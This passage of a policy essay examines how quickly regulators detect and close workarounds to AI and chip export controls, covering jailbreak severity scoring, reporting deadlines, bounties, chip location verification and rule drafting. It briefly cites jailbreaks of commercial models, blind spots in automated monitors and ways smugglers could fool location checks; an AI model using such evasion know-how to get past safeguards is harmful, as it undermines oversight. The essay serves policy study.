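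In Anthropic's draft, the four scores add up to a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance when a fix is unlikely soon, but cannot lower it. Capability gain matters most because a score of zero there makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

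According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, which would presumably make it CJS-0. The government could dispute that score, but the dispute would be about something testers can check.

The draft doesn't settle who should do the grading. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies contest the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own timelines for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk.

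Measuring capability gain against existing tools also means that a jailbreak of a well-protected model scores lower if another company's poorly protected model already gives the same help with an attack, even though the total danger is no smaller. This could happen often, given how cheaply FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for AI jailbreaks in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The system is still a proposal, and even if every developer adopted it, the Commerce Department could send another letter without consulting the score. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools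 at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

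## Noticing evasion and deciding sooner

The Fable 5 order took effect within days because Amazon's researchers had already found the bypass and one agency could act without waiting for others. Most of the slower responses lacked one of those conditions. Better detection would have helped with the smuggled servers, whose location officials didn't know, but not with rented computing, which they knew about for years without settling on a rule they would enforce.

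### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules include deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
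|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

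These deadlines start only when the company learns about the incident. If a problem goes unnoticed for 60 days and the company reports it 15 days later, officials hear about it on day 75. With a 72-hour deadline, they would still hear about it only on day 63.

They also leave out much of what counts as evasion here. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a jailbreak that has hurt nobody would rarely qualify. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have triggered a report under any of the three.

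Reporting takes companies some staff time, and a much lower threshold would give officials too many minor reports to review. If the deadlines are failing, newspapers or courts will learn of incidents before the regulator does. California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether officials learn of incidents any sooner.

### Insiders, bounties and customer checks

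Insiders can reveal evasion that a company's records conceal. In the Super Micro case, employees allegedly prepared false paperwork for their colleagues. An outside auditor would struggle to detect this, but a co-worker might notice it. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and report them, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have BIS reward whistleblowers who bring credible information about chip smuggling (Senator Warner's office, 2026). FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records that the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, and lists no later action.

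Some evidence suggests that rewarding whistleblowers works. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the study in US health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The main drawbacks are the payments and the time spent checking bad tips. Rewards would be failing if prosecutors kept uncovering schemes that many employees had known about and none had reported.

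Bug bounties pay outsiders to report a weakness instead of using or selling it. The right price depends on how hard weaknesses are to find. FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for an average of $58, so a $500 bounty would probably attract more reports than the company could handle. The same bounty for GPT-5.6 Sol, on which FAR.AI's random search found nothing, would attract few serious attempts. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the model is secure or that the price is too low. Jailbreaks that circulate on forums but are never submitted suggest that the price is too low. A bounty also doesn't speed up repairs, for which companies still set their own deadlines.

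Customer identity checks can reveal a problem before any evasion happens. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia won't allocate chips to companies that rent out computing until they name their customers and say how much capacity each one needs. Honest customers bear part of the burden. A server seller with a hub in Malaysia complains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that customers who have already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

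These checks stopped the Thai orders but not the $2.5 billion of purchases in the Super Micro case. Sellers earn money from each sale, so someone else should test their checks. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached China. Comparing such findings with sellers' lists of approved customers would show how many evaders had passed the checks.

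### Checking where chips are

Once a chip leaves the United States, BIS mostly relies on paperwork and occasional visits to know where it is. Location verification would give it more frequent evidence. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a message signed by a secret key stored inside it. If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark can be no more than

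*d* = *vt*/2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. A chip that replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 km of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a quick reply proves the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove it is far away, because whoever controls the chip can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The operator can also unplug the chip. A useful rule would therefore treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to inspect the site, without waiting for proof that the chip is in China.

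Regular checks could have helped in the Super Micro case. The alleged replicas looked like servers but had no working chips to respond to a signal. If the buyer had had to connect each server soon after delivery and have it respond to a signal every week, the missing servers could have been discovered long before December 2025. However, at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks, or about $170 million a week, so even with weekly checks, many would have been diverted before anyone noticed.

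The checks would cost little compared with those sums. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the software update might cost under $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, not including the cost of investigating alerts.

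Nvidia already has a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require computing-rental companies outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The same article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. Signal timing also can't show who is using a chip, so it doesn't address rented computing.

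*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that a smuggler with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key, which would let another device answer in its place. The paper proposes recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead. This method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill that would require it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, says working prototypes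 exist on Nvidia's H100. These claims suggest that basic checks are feasible, though nobody has shown that they withstand well-funded smugglers.

The security and privacy objections are stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. Timing checks don't need a back door or a remote "kill switch", and they don't reveal the data a chip is processing, so they should add little risk if the software is well made. But they would show a US agency where other countries' data centres are. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing the trust of foreign customers, some of whom might turn to Huawei.

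Those worries would grow if the system could also act on what it finds. Existing methods only report a location and leave the response to an exporter, regulator or inspector. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an additional chip that would build enforcement into the hardware. This could make the enforcing stage almost instant, but foreign buyers would have good reason to see it as a kill switch.

### The Chip Security Act

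The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The Chip Security Act wasn't law as of December 4, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

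The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027.

The Act doesn't necessarily require location tracking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. An attestation adds little, since smugglers already sign false papers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. Replicas could fool announced audits, as they allegedly did in the Super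 Micro case. CSET rates timing checks combined with physical inspection as the most feasible option. The combination also makes sense because replicas can't answer a signal, and an inspector can find a device that is answering for a missing chip.

The Act would require BIS to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work. A useful report would include how many missing chips the system found first and how many turned up in China while still appearing to be elsewhere.

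### Testing before release

A government that tests a model before its release can find some weaknesses before anyone uses them. If someone later reports a jailbreak, the government can compare it with the earlier test results, which should shorten diagnosis. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that could give US agencies access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

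Thirty days is enough for skilled testers to find many jailbreaks, since the UK AI Security Institute often needed only hours. It may also be enough to fix one, as Anthropic trained and deployed its new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks. But it is too short for other companies to fix software flaws that the model discovers, because creating a patch typically takes longer, and customers must then install it.

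The Commerce Department reportedly approved Fable 5 shortly before ordering it offline, which suggests that advance testing can miss things. Either the testers missed the bypass or officials later judged it differently. One way to track such failures is to count the serious jailbreaks that outsiders report in government-tested models soon after release. The public can't do this yet, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

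Early access costs companies up to a month of sales if they wait for the results. It also lets more people handle an unreleased model, which makes a theft or leak somewhat more likely.

### Triggers and delegated powers

After officials understand a problem, they still have to decide what to do, but they can make part of that decision in advance by setting a trigger, which is a measurable event that requires a specific action. Many AI companies' safety frameworks use triggers. If tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability, the company must add specific safeguards before releasing it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

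A trigger saves time only if someone measures the event and has to act on the result. Suppose a decision normally takes 100 days, and a trigger would reduce that to zero. If officials measure only half of the events in time, and act on only half of those, the trigger saves an average of 25 days. The time between tests also adds delay. A company that tests for a dangerous ability every six months will respond three months late on average, even if it acts on the day it finds the ability.

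US banking law has tested both conditions. Since the early 1990s, supervisors have normally had to close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. Congress added this rule after supervisors had let failing banks stay open, a delay that Kane had criticised. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the mandatory triggers hadn't prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because a bank's reported capital falls only after its problems are well advanced.

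Several commitments in the Fable 5 settlement lack these elements. Anthropic agreed to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, but the published terms don't define "quickly". The commerce secretary can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change", which leaves the whole decision for later. A more useful agreement might require the company to block a jailbreak within 72 hours, or suspend the affected feature, if CAISI reproduces the jailbreak and finds that it gives attackers a specified advantage over what other available models offer. Such a trigger would fail if testers needed weeks to reproduce a jailbreak, or if officials kept granting exceptions.

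When a limit will clearly need updating, a legislature can delegate the power to update it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can change this threshold without a new law. Parliament or the Council has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. By comparison, the Act itself took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. California's legislature kept more control. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Delegation reduces democratic control somewhat, and it achieves nothing if the agency doesn't use its power. One warning sign would be a threshold that stays the same for years while developers need less and less compute to reach the same ability.

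A government can still choose to wait, as the United States did with the Affiliates Rule. Congress can slow some of these decisions or make them more public. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This would make the controls harder to relax, but it wouldn't make BIS any quicker to close a loophole.

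### Rules that take effect before comments

An interim final rule binds people first and lets them comment afterwards. This mainly shortens the time between choosing a fix and bringing it into force. BIS used one for its November 2026 rule on rented computing. Waiting for the comment period to end would have added 61 days, plus the time needed to read the comments. The whole response took at least 37 months, so avoiding that wait shortened it by only about 5%.

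Short notice can still help when buyers would otherwise stockpile during the waiting period, but it means BIS learns about mistakes only once they are causing trouble. Timura and Toussaint (2026) write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the Affiliates Rule took effect on one day's notice and brought tens of thousands of additional companies under the restrictions. They write that the burden of checking ownership fell especially heavily on small and medium-sized exporters.

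Comments can also bring out evidence that an agency hasn't disclosed. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the November rule for not giving the evidence against each of the five countries it labels high-risk. If BIS leaves the rule "interim" for years, or has to keep correcting it through informal guidance, it will have skipped comments before issuing the rule and failed to use them afterward.

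### When an agency is nearly full

BIS has about 500 staff to cover everything from aircraft parts to AI chips. Timura and Toussaint write that a series of longtime senior officials left in 2025, the pace of new rules slowed, and licence waits reached their longest in more than 30 years. Many of BIS's tools add to its workload, since a new licence requirement produces applications and a tracking system produces alerts.

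An office doesn't need to be overloaded to be slow. Suppose it can finish *μ* cases a week on average, and *λ* new ones arrive. If cases arrive at random, vary widely in difficulty and go through one at a time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to completion:

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

For an office that can finish 10 cases a week, the results are as follows. Little's law gives the last column.

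| New cases a week | Share of capacity in use | Average time per case | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

Between the first row and the last, the workload roughly doubles but the delay becomes 50 times as long. This happens because staff can't use idle time in slow periods to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. When many cases arrive together, the office needs spare capacity to catch up. An office at 99% of capacity has almost none, so a backlog from one busy week can last for months.

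Small changes in staffing therefore have large effects near the limit. If 9.9 cases arrive each week, raising weekly capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from 10 weeks to less than one. At 5 cases a week, the same increase would save only about 1.3 hours of a 40-hour working week. If an office that receives 9 cases a week loses staff and its capacity falls from 10 to 9, its backlog will tend to grow for as long as the shortage lasts. New recruits don't immediately make up for the loss of an experienced officer, because someone has to train them.

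The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to create work for 10 more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Congress would have to provide the money separately. If it doesn't, the law would add work to an agency whose licence queue is already unusually slow. More BIS staff wouldn't shorten the time an application spends with other departments, so an agency should record where each case is waiting before it hires.

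### Can automated monitoring help?

Automated monitoring can watch far more chips, accounts and requests than people can, but people still have to investigate the alerts. Suppose a system checks 100,000 chips each week and smugglers have moved 50 of them. If it catches 95% of the moved chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 48 real alerts and 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in twenty is real, and an office that can investigate 10 a week would fall behind immediately.

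Grouping the alerts helps a great deal because smugglers tend to move whole servers or shipments, while ordinary faults usually affect a few chips at a time. If 48 chips at one site stop responding on the same day, investigators can treat them as one urgent case and leave scattered faults for the next routine visit. Anthropic used similar logic to detect fake accounts.

AI could also speed up routine licensing work, such as tracing company ownership or spotting inconsistent paperwork. In the queue example, this would raise *μ* without new staff. But automated checks have blind spots that repeated use doesn't remove, as OpenAI's monitors and FAR.AI's graders showed. A rule-maker can test for this by secretly planting known cases, such as a chip that testers move with permission, and measuring how many the system finds and how long staff take to respond. If the system finds the cases but nobody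 opens the alerts for a month, a better detector won't shorten that delay.

### Which stage to shorten first

The timing sheet shows where a tool could help. Suppose a response takes 60 days to notice a problem, 5 to diagnose it, 20 to decide, 3 to bring the fix into force and 2 to enforce it, for a total of 90 days. Halving the noticing stage would save 30 days, while halving all four other stages would save only 15. The rule-maker should work on noticing first and then time the stages again, because after two halvings noticing would take 15 days and deciding, at 20 days, would be the longest stage.

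| Case | Longest known stage | Tools that could shorten it | Tools that would change little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Noticing, up to 26 months | Location checks, surprise inspections, rewards for insiders | Interim final rules |
| H20 chip | Deciding, most of 14 months | A performance trigger with a duty to act | Location checks |
| Rented computing | Deciding, more than two years | A clear duty in law | A shorter comment period |
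| Fake Claude accounts | Enforcing, as new accounts replaced banned ones | Stricter identity checks | Incident-reporting deadlines |

If the sheet is missing a date for what might be the longest stage, the first step is to find that date. Some long stages can't be shortened, for example when a government is holding back a rule as part of a trade deal. In that case, it is better to try to shorten the next-longest stage.

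A day saved in deciding prevents as much exposure as a day saved in noticing, because either one closes the workaround a day earlier. The exposure prevented is what would have happened on the last day the workaround was open, which is the day of heaviest use if use is growing. A rule-maker who can shorten either stage should therefore choose the one that takes fewer resources per day saved.

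## Writing rules that cover workarounds in advance

Even a fast rule-maker has to amend a narrow rule for each new workaround. A broader rule needs fewer amendments because it covers some workarounds before they appear. In Little's law, a faster response lowers *W*, the time each workaround stays open, while broader drafting lowers *λ*, the rate at which new ones appear. Suppose evaders find 12 workarounds a year and the rule-maker takes six months to close each one, so six are open on average. If a redrafted rule covers nine of the 12 in advance, the average falls to 1.5. Without the redraft, the rule-maker would have to close each workaround in about six weeks to get the same result.

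### Lists, thresholds, classes and standards

In 2022, a government that wanted to keep chips like Nvidia's A100 out of China could have written the rule in several ways. A ban on the A100 by name would have been the easiest to evade, since it would not have covered a chip with a new model number. BIS set numerical limits instead, and Nvidia slowed the A800's connections to get under one of them. A ban on every data-centre chip would have covered the A800, but also many weaker chips that were not a concern. A ban on any chip that gives substantial help in training large models would also have covered the A800, but Nvidia and BIS would have argued over what "substantial" meant.

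| Form of rule | How easily people evade it | Certainty for those who comply | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of names or products | Very easily, with a new company or a renamed product | High, since they can look up the name | New names appear faster than officials add them |
| Numerical threshold | Easily, if they can stay just below the number at little cost | High, if they can measure the quantity | The number stops matching the danger |
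| Whole class | With more effort, since they need a substitute outside the class | Moderate, since they must work out what belongs to it | It covers harmless members and misses outside substitutes |
| Broad standard of purpose or effect | With difficulty, though they can dispute its meaning | Low, until courts or officials have decided some cases | Enforcement is slow and inconsistent |

Replacing a list with a broader standard can move delay from the deciding stage on the timing sheet to the enforcing stage. Officials spend less time deciding what to add to the rule, but more time proving that it covers a particular case.

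### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer that stops training at 9×10^24 FLOP therefore can't be sure of escaping the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

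California's SB 53 uses only numerical thresholds to determine whom it covers. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the compute count includes fine-tuning. A developer that uses 9×10^25 operations to train a model and 3×10^25 to fine-tune it therefore exceeds the compute threshold, even though neither stage does so alone.

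| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Can officials cover a model below the compute line? | Yes, by a Commission decision | No |
| Who can change the numbers? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

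California's lawmakers considered a more flexible version, which would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. They removed that power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due by January 1, 2027. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53.

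Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and governments had urged the European Commission to revise its 2023 threshold, but that by April it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, so a rule meant for a few exceptional models may soon cover many ordinary ones.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 6×10^24 in 2029, which is below both thresholds, even if its developer made no attempt to evade them. The Commission could still designate such a model, but California would first have to amend its law.

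### Counting a group as one company

Suppose one company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and a second company sells access to it. Each has $300 million in annual revenue, which is below California's $500 million threshold. If they are affiliates, California counts their revenue together, for a total of $600 million, and the company that trained the model owes the heavier duties. Splitting a business in two therefore doesn't avoid those duties if the same people still control both halves.

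California's *SB 53* (2025) treats companies as affiliates when one controls the other, directly or through intermediaries, or when both are under common control. The definition covers sister companies as well as parents and subsidiaries, but not independent companies linked only by a contract. Partial ownership is harder to classify. A founder who owns 45% of each of two companies may control both if thousands of small investors hold the other shares, but probably not if a single rival holds them all.

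It is not known whether any developer has split itself up to stay below the line. The law had applied for less than a year by December 2026, and an outsider would struggle to tell such a split from an ordinary reorganisation. Developers may also have little reason to split, because ignoring a duty might cost less than restructuring to avoid it. An analysis by the California Legislature puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the example group's revenue.

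Even a developer that doesn't restructure can get a delay, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't owe the heavier duties until January 2028. A rule that counted the most recent four quarters would shorten this delay, but companies would have to check their status more often.

### Ownership tests

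An ownership test extends restrictions from the companies named on a list to any company in which they own a large enough share, as the suspended Affiliates Rule would do at 50% ownership. The wording in BIS (2025) also covers chains of companies. If a listed company owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the restrictions apply to the third company even though the listed one has only a 25% economic interest in it.

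A listed company can escape by selling shares to a friendly investor until it holds 49%. A test of control, like California's, would make this harder, but an exporter can't look up control in a share register. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing instead uses the location of the customer's ultimate parent's headquarters, which is usually easier to find out, although a company can move its headquarters or add a new parent company above it.

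The burden of tracing owners falls mostly on exporters who have done nothing wrong. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that an exporter who knows a customer has a listed owner, but can't determine how much that owner holds, has to get a licence.

Suppose an exporter has 2,000 foreign customers and needs half an hour to check each one. That comes to 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. If 1% of the customers have a listed owner whose share is unclear, the exporter must also apply for 20 licences. BIS estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that its application form takes 29.7 minutes, so the 20 applications would add only about ten hours of paperwork. Waiting for BIS to decide would take far longer, because its licence queue is slow.

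These costs are easy to justify for a company that sells chipmaking machines for millions of dollars each, since even a week of research adds little to the price, but much harder for one that ships cheap parts to thousands of buyers. BIS could keep most of the benefit by limiting the test to its most sensitive goods. It could also publish the ownership links it finds, so that exporters don't each have to repeat the search.

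### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to get around a rule. In California, such a clause could let officials combine the revenue of two companies that had split only to stay below $500 million, even if nobody still controlled both. Officials would look for signs such as a split shortly before the deadline with no commercial reason.

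British tax law shows why a government might want an explicit clause. British courts already try to interpret tax statutes in light of their purpose, but they infer that purpose mainly from the wording. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) describes a 2011 case in which a judge reluctantly sided with taxpayers who had received benefits that Parliament "cannot possibly have intended". An independent review then advised against a very broad anti-avoidance rule and recommended a narrower one aimed at abusive arrangements. The government planned to include the narrower rule in the 2013 Finance Bill as a backstop to more specific rules.

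Purpose alone would be a poor test for chips, because any company that redesigns a product to comply with a new limit means to stay below it, as Nvidia did with the A800. A useful clause would also consider the effect, for example whether the redesigned chip gives buyers most of the ability that the rule was meant to deny them. The A800 matched the A100's arithmetic speed, so BIS would have had a strong case under such a clause. If Nvidia had instead sold a chip with a tenth of that speed, it would probably have been doing what the government wanted.

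Such clauses also take a long time to enforce. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, won 51 of the 60 avoidance cases that courts decided after April 2010, without the new clause. But it still had 41,000 open cases involving schemes used by individuals and small companies, and proving that a scheme didn't work could take many years.

### Fentanyl and its chemical relatives

The United States has tried to control variants of fentanyl with lists, a broad standard and a class rule. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and chemists can alter its molecule slightly to make an analogue not named in any law. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to ban analogues one at a time. Prosecutors could also use a 1986 law against unlisted drugs that are "substantially similar" to a banned one in structure and effect. But the Justice Department considers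 such prosecutions burdensome because they raise complex scientific questions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Different juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance.

On February 6, 2018, the DEA temporarily banned the whole class of fentanyl-related substances, which it defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's molecule. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined the ban's results.

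| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement reports of analogues not banned by name | 7,058 in 2016–17 | 787 in 2018–19 |
| Seizures of fentanyl and analogues arriving from China | 352 in fiscal 2018 | 10 in fiscal 2020, through July |
| Seizures of fentanyl and analogues arriving from Mexico | 220 in fiscal 2018 | 669 in fiscal 2020, through July |

The first row shows a fall of 89%, but the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of 11 analogues that the DEA had banned by name shortly before the class rule. If the earlier figure includes those 11, as seems likely, the fair comparison is between 7,058 and 5,852, a fall of only 17%. A better test of the class rule would leave the 11 out of both periods. GAO didn't determine what caused the decline, and DEA officials partly credited the individual bans and China.

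China introduced a class-wide ban in May 2019. Seizures from China had already been falling for more than a year, perhaps because manufacturers expected the law or because US inspections had improved. Meanwhile, criminal groups imported more of the raw ingredients into Mexico and made fentanyl there. Combined seizures from the two countries rose from 572 in fiscal 2018 to 679 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. These figures don't separate fentanyl from its analogues, so the class rules may have reduced the supply of new variants even though the total opioid supply didn't fall. Congress made the US class rule permanent in July 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025).

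The class may include thousands of substances, many of which nobody has made yet. Some may turn out to be harmless or medically useful, but the DEA can't remove one from the class until health officials complete a full scientific review of it. Civil rights groups told GAO that courts could convict people over substances with no harmful effect. In 2019 a group of federal agencies recommended an easier way to remove harmless substances.

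A chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to the class without first proving that it is dangerous. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule covering every model derived from a named set of weights, since investigators could compare a fork's weights with the original. Officials wouldn't have to list each new fork, but the rule wouldn't cover a similar model trained from scratch. Compute thresholds are less like the fentanyl rule because they measure how much computation went into a model instead of how it is built.

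The shift to Mexico resembles a jailbreaker's switch to another company's model, and data on the blocked class alone would miss either one.

### Duties to disclose new schemes

Since 2004, Britain has required the designers and sellers of many tax avoidance schemes to report each new scheme to HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which anyone using the scheme must put on their tax return. Under British law, these schemes are avoidance because they involve no fraud, though they count as evasion in the broad sense used here.

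This can greatly reduce the time needed to notice a workaround. HMRC previously learned of most schemes from tax returns, which weren't due until months after the tax year ended. In one case, a promoter disclosed a scheme on March 5, 2012, and ministers announced a change in the law on March 13. Parliament later made the change effective from that date, so nobody could profit by rushing to use the scheme before the law passed. But those eight days cover only the end of the response time, because HMRC estimated that tens of millions of pounds in tax were already at risk when it learned of the scheme.

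Promoters disclosed 607 tax avoidance schemes in 2005–06 and 131 in 2011–12. Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) counts 77 in the year to September 2013. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance* puts the fall in disclosures since 2005–06 at more than 95%, which implies about 30 a year or fewer. According to HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), the tax lost to marketed schemes fell from an estimated £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to about £0.5 billion.

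The first of those estimates comes from after the rules began, so there is no clean comparison with earlier years. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) gives about £0.2 billion for 2023–24, but this can't be compared with the £1.5 billion because HMRC has since changed its method and revised its earlier figures only as far back as 2015–16. The National Audit Office lists other possible causes of a decline, including changes in public attitudes, company governance and tax rates. HMRC estimated in 2009 that disclosure was bringing in an extra £225 million to £650 million a year.

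A fall in disclosures can also mean that promoters are hiding more schemes. The National Audit Office found that promoters could often avoid a penalty by getting a lawyer's opinion that they didn't have to disclose. HMRC had opened 365 inquiries since 2007 but had imposed only 11 penalties of £5,000 each. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* describes how the agency later started using payroll data to find schemes that promoters had concealed. New powers let it force 48 schemes onto the register by the end of 2024. In November 2025 the government announced that HMRC would be able to impose disclosure penalties without asking a tribunal (HMRC, 2025).

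The number of schemes is also a poor measure of exposure, because one scheme can have thousands of users. About 36,000 people used avoidance schemes in 2022–23, long after most of the fall in disclosures. Parliament made 93 changes to tax law between 2004 and 2012, but promoters kept adapting. At the end of that period they were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, many of them variations on older ones. In response, HMRC sometimes recommended broader laws that covered a range of similar schemes.

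For AI, a disclosure duty would work best on companies that officials can find and punish, since smugglers and anonymous makers of forks would ignore it. The duty could require chip designers to notify BIS before selling a product that falls just below a limit, and computing-rental companies to report new arrangements for customers from restricted countries. Notice of the A800 or H20 would have saved little time, since officials knew about both chips long before they acted. Notice of rental contracts would have been more useful, because officials had no reliable total for how much computing Chinese companies were renting.

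### Permission before action

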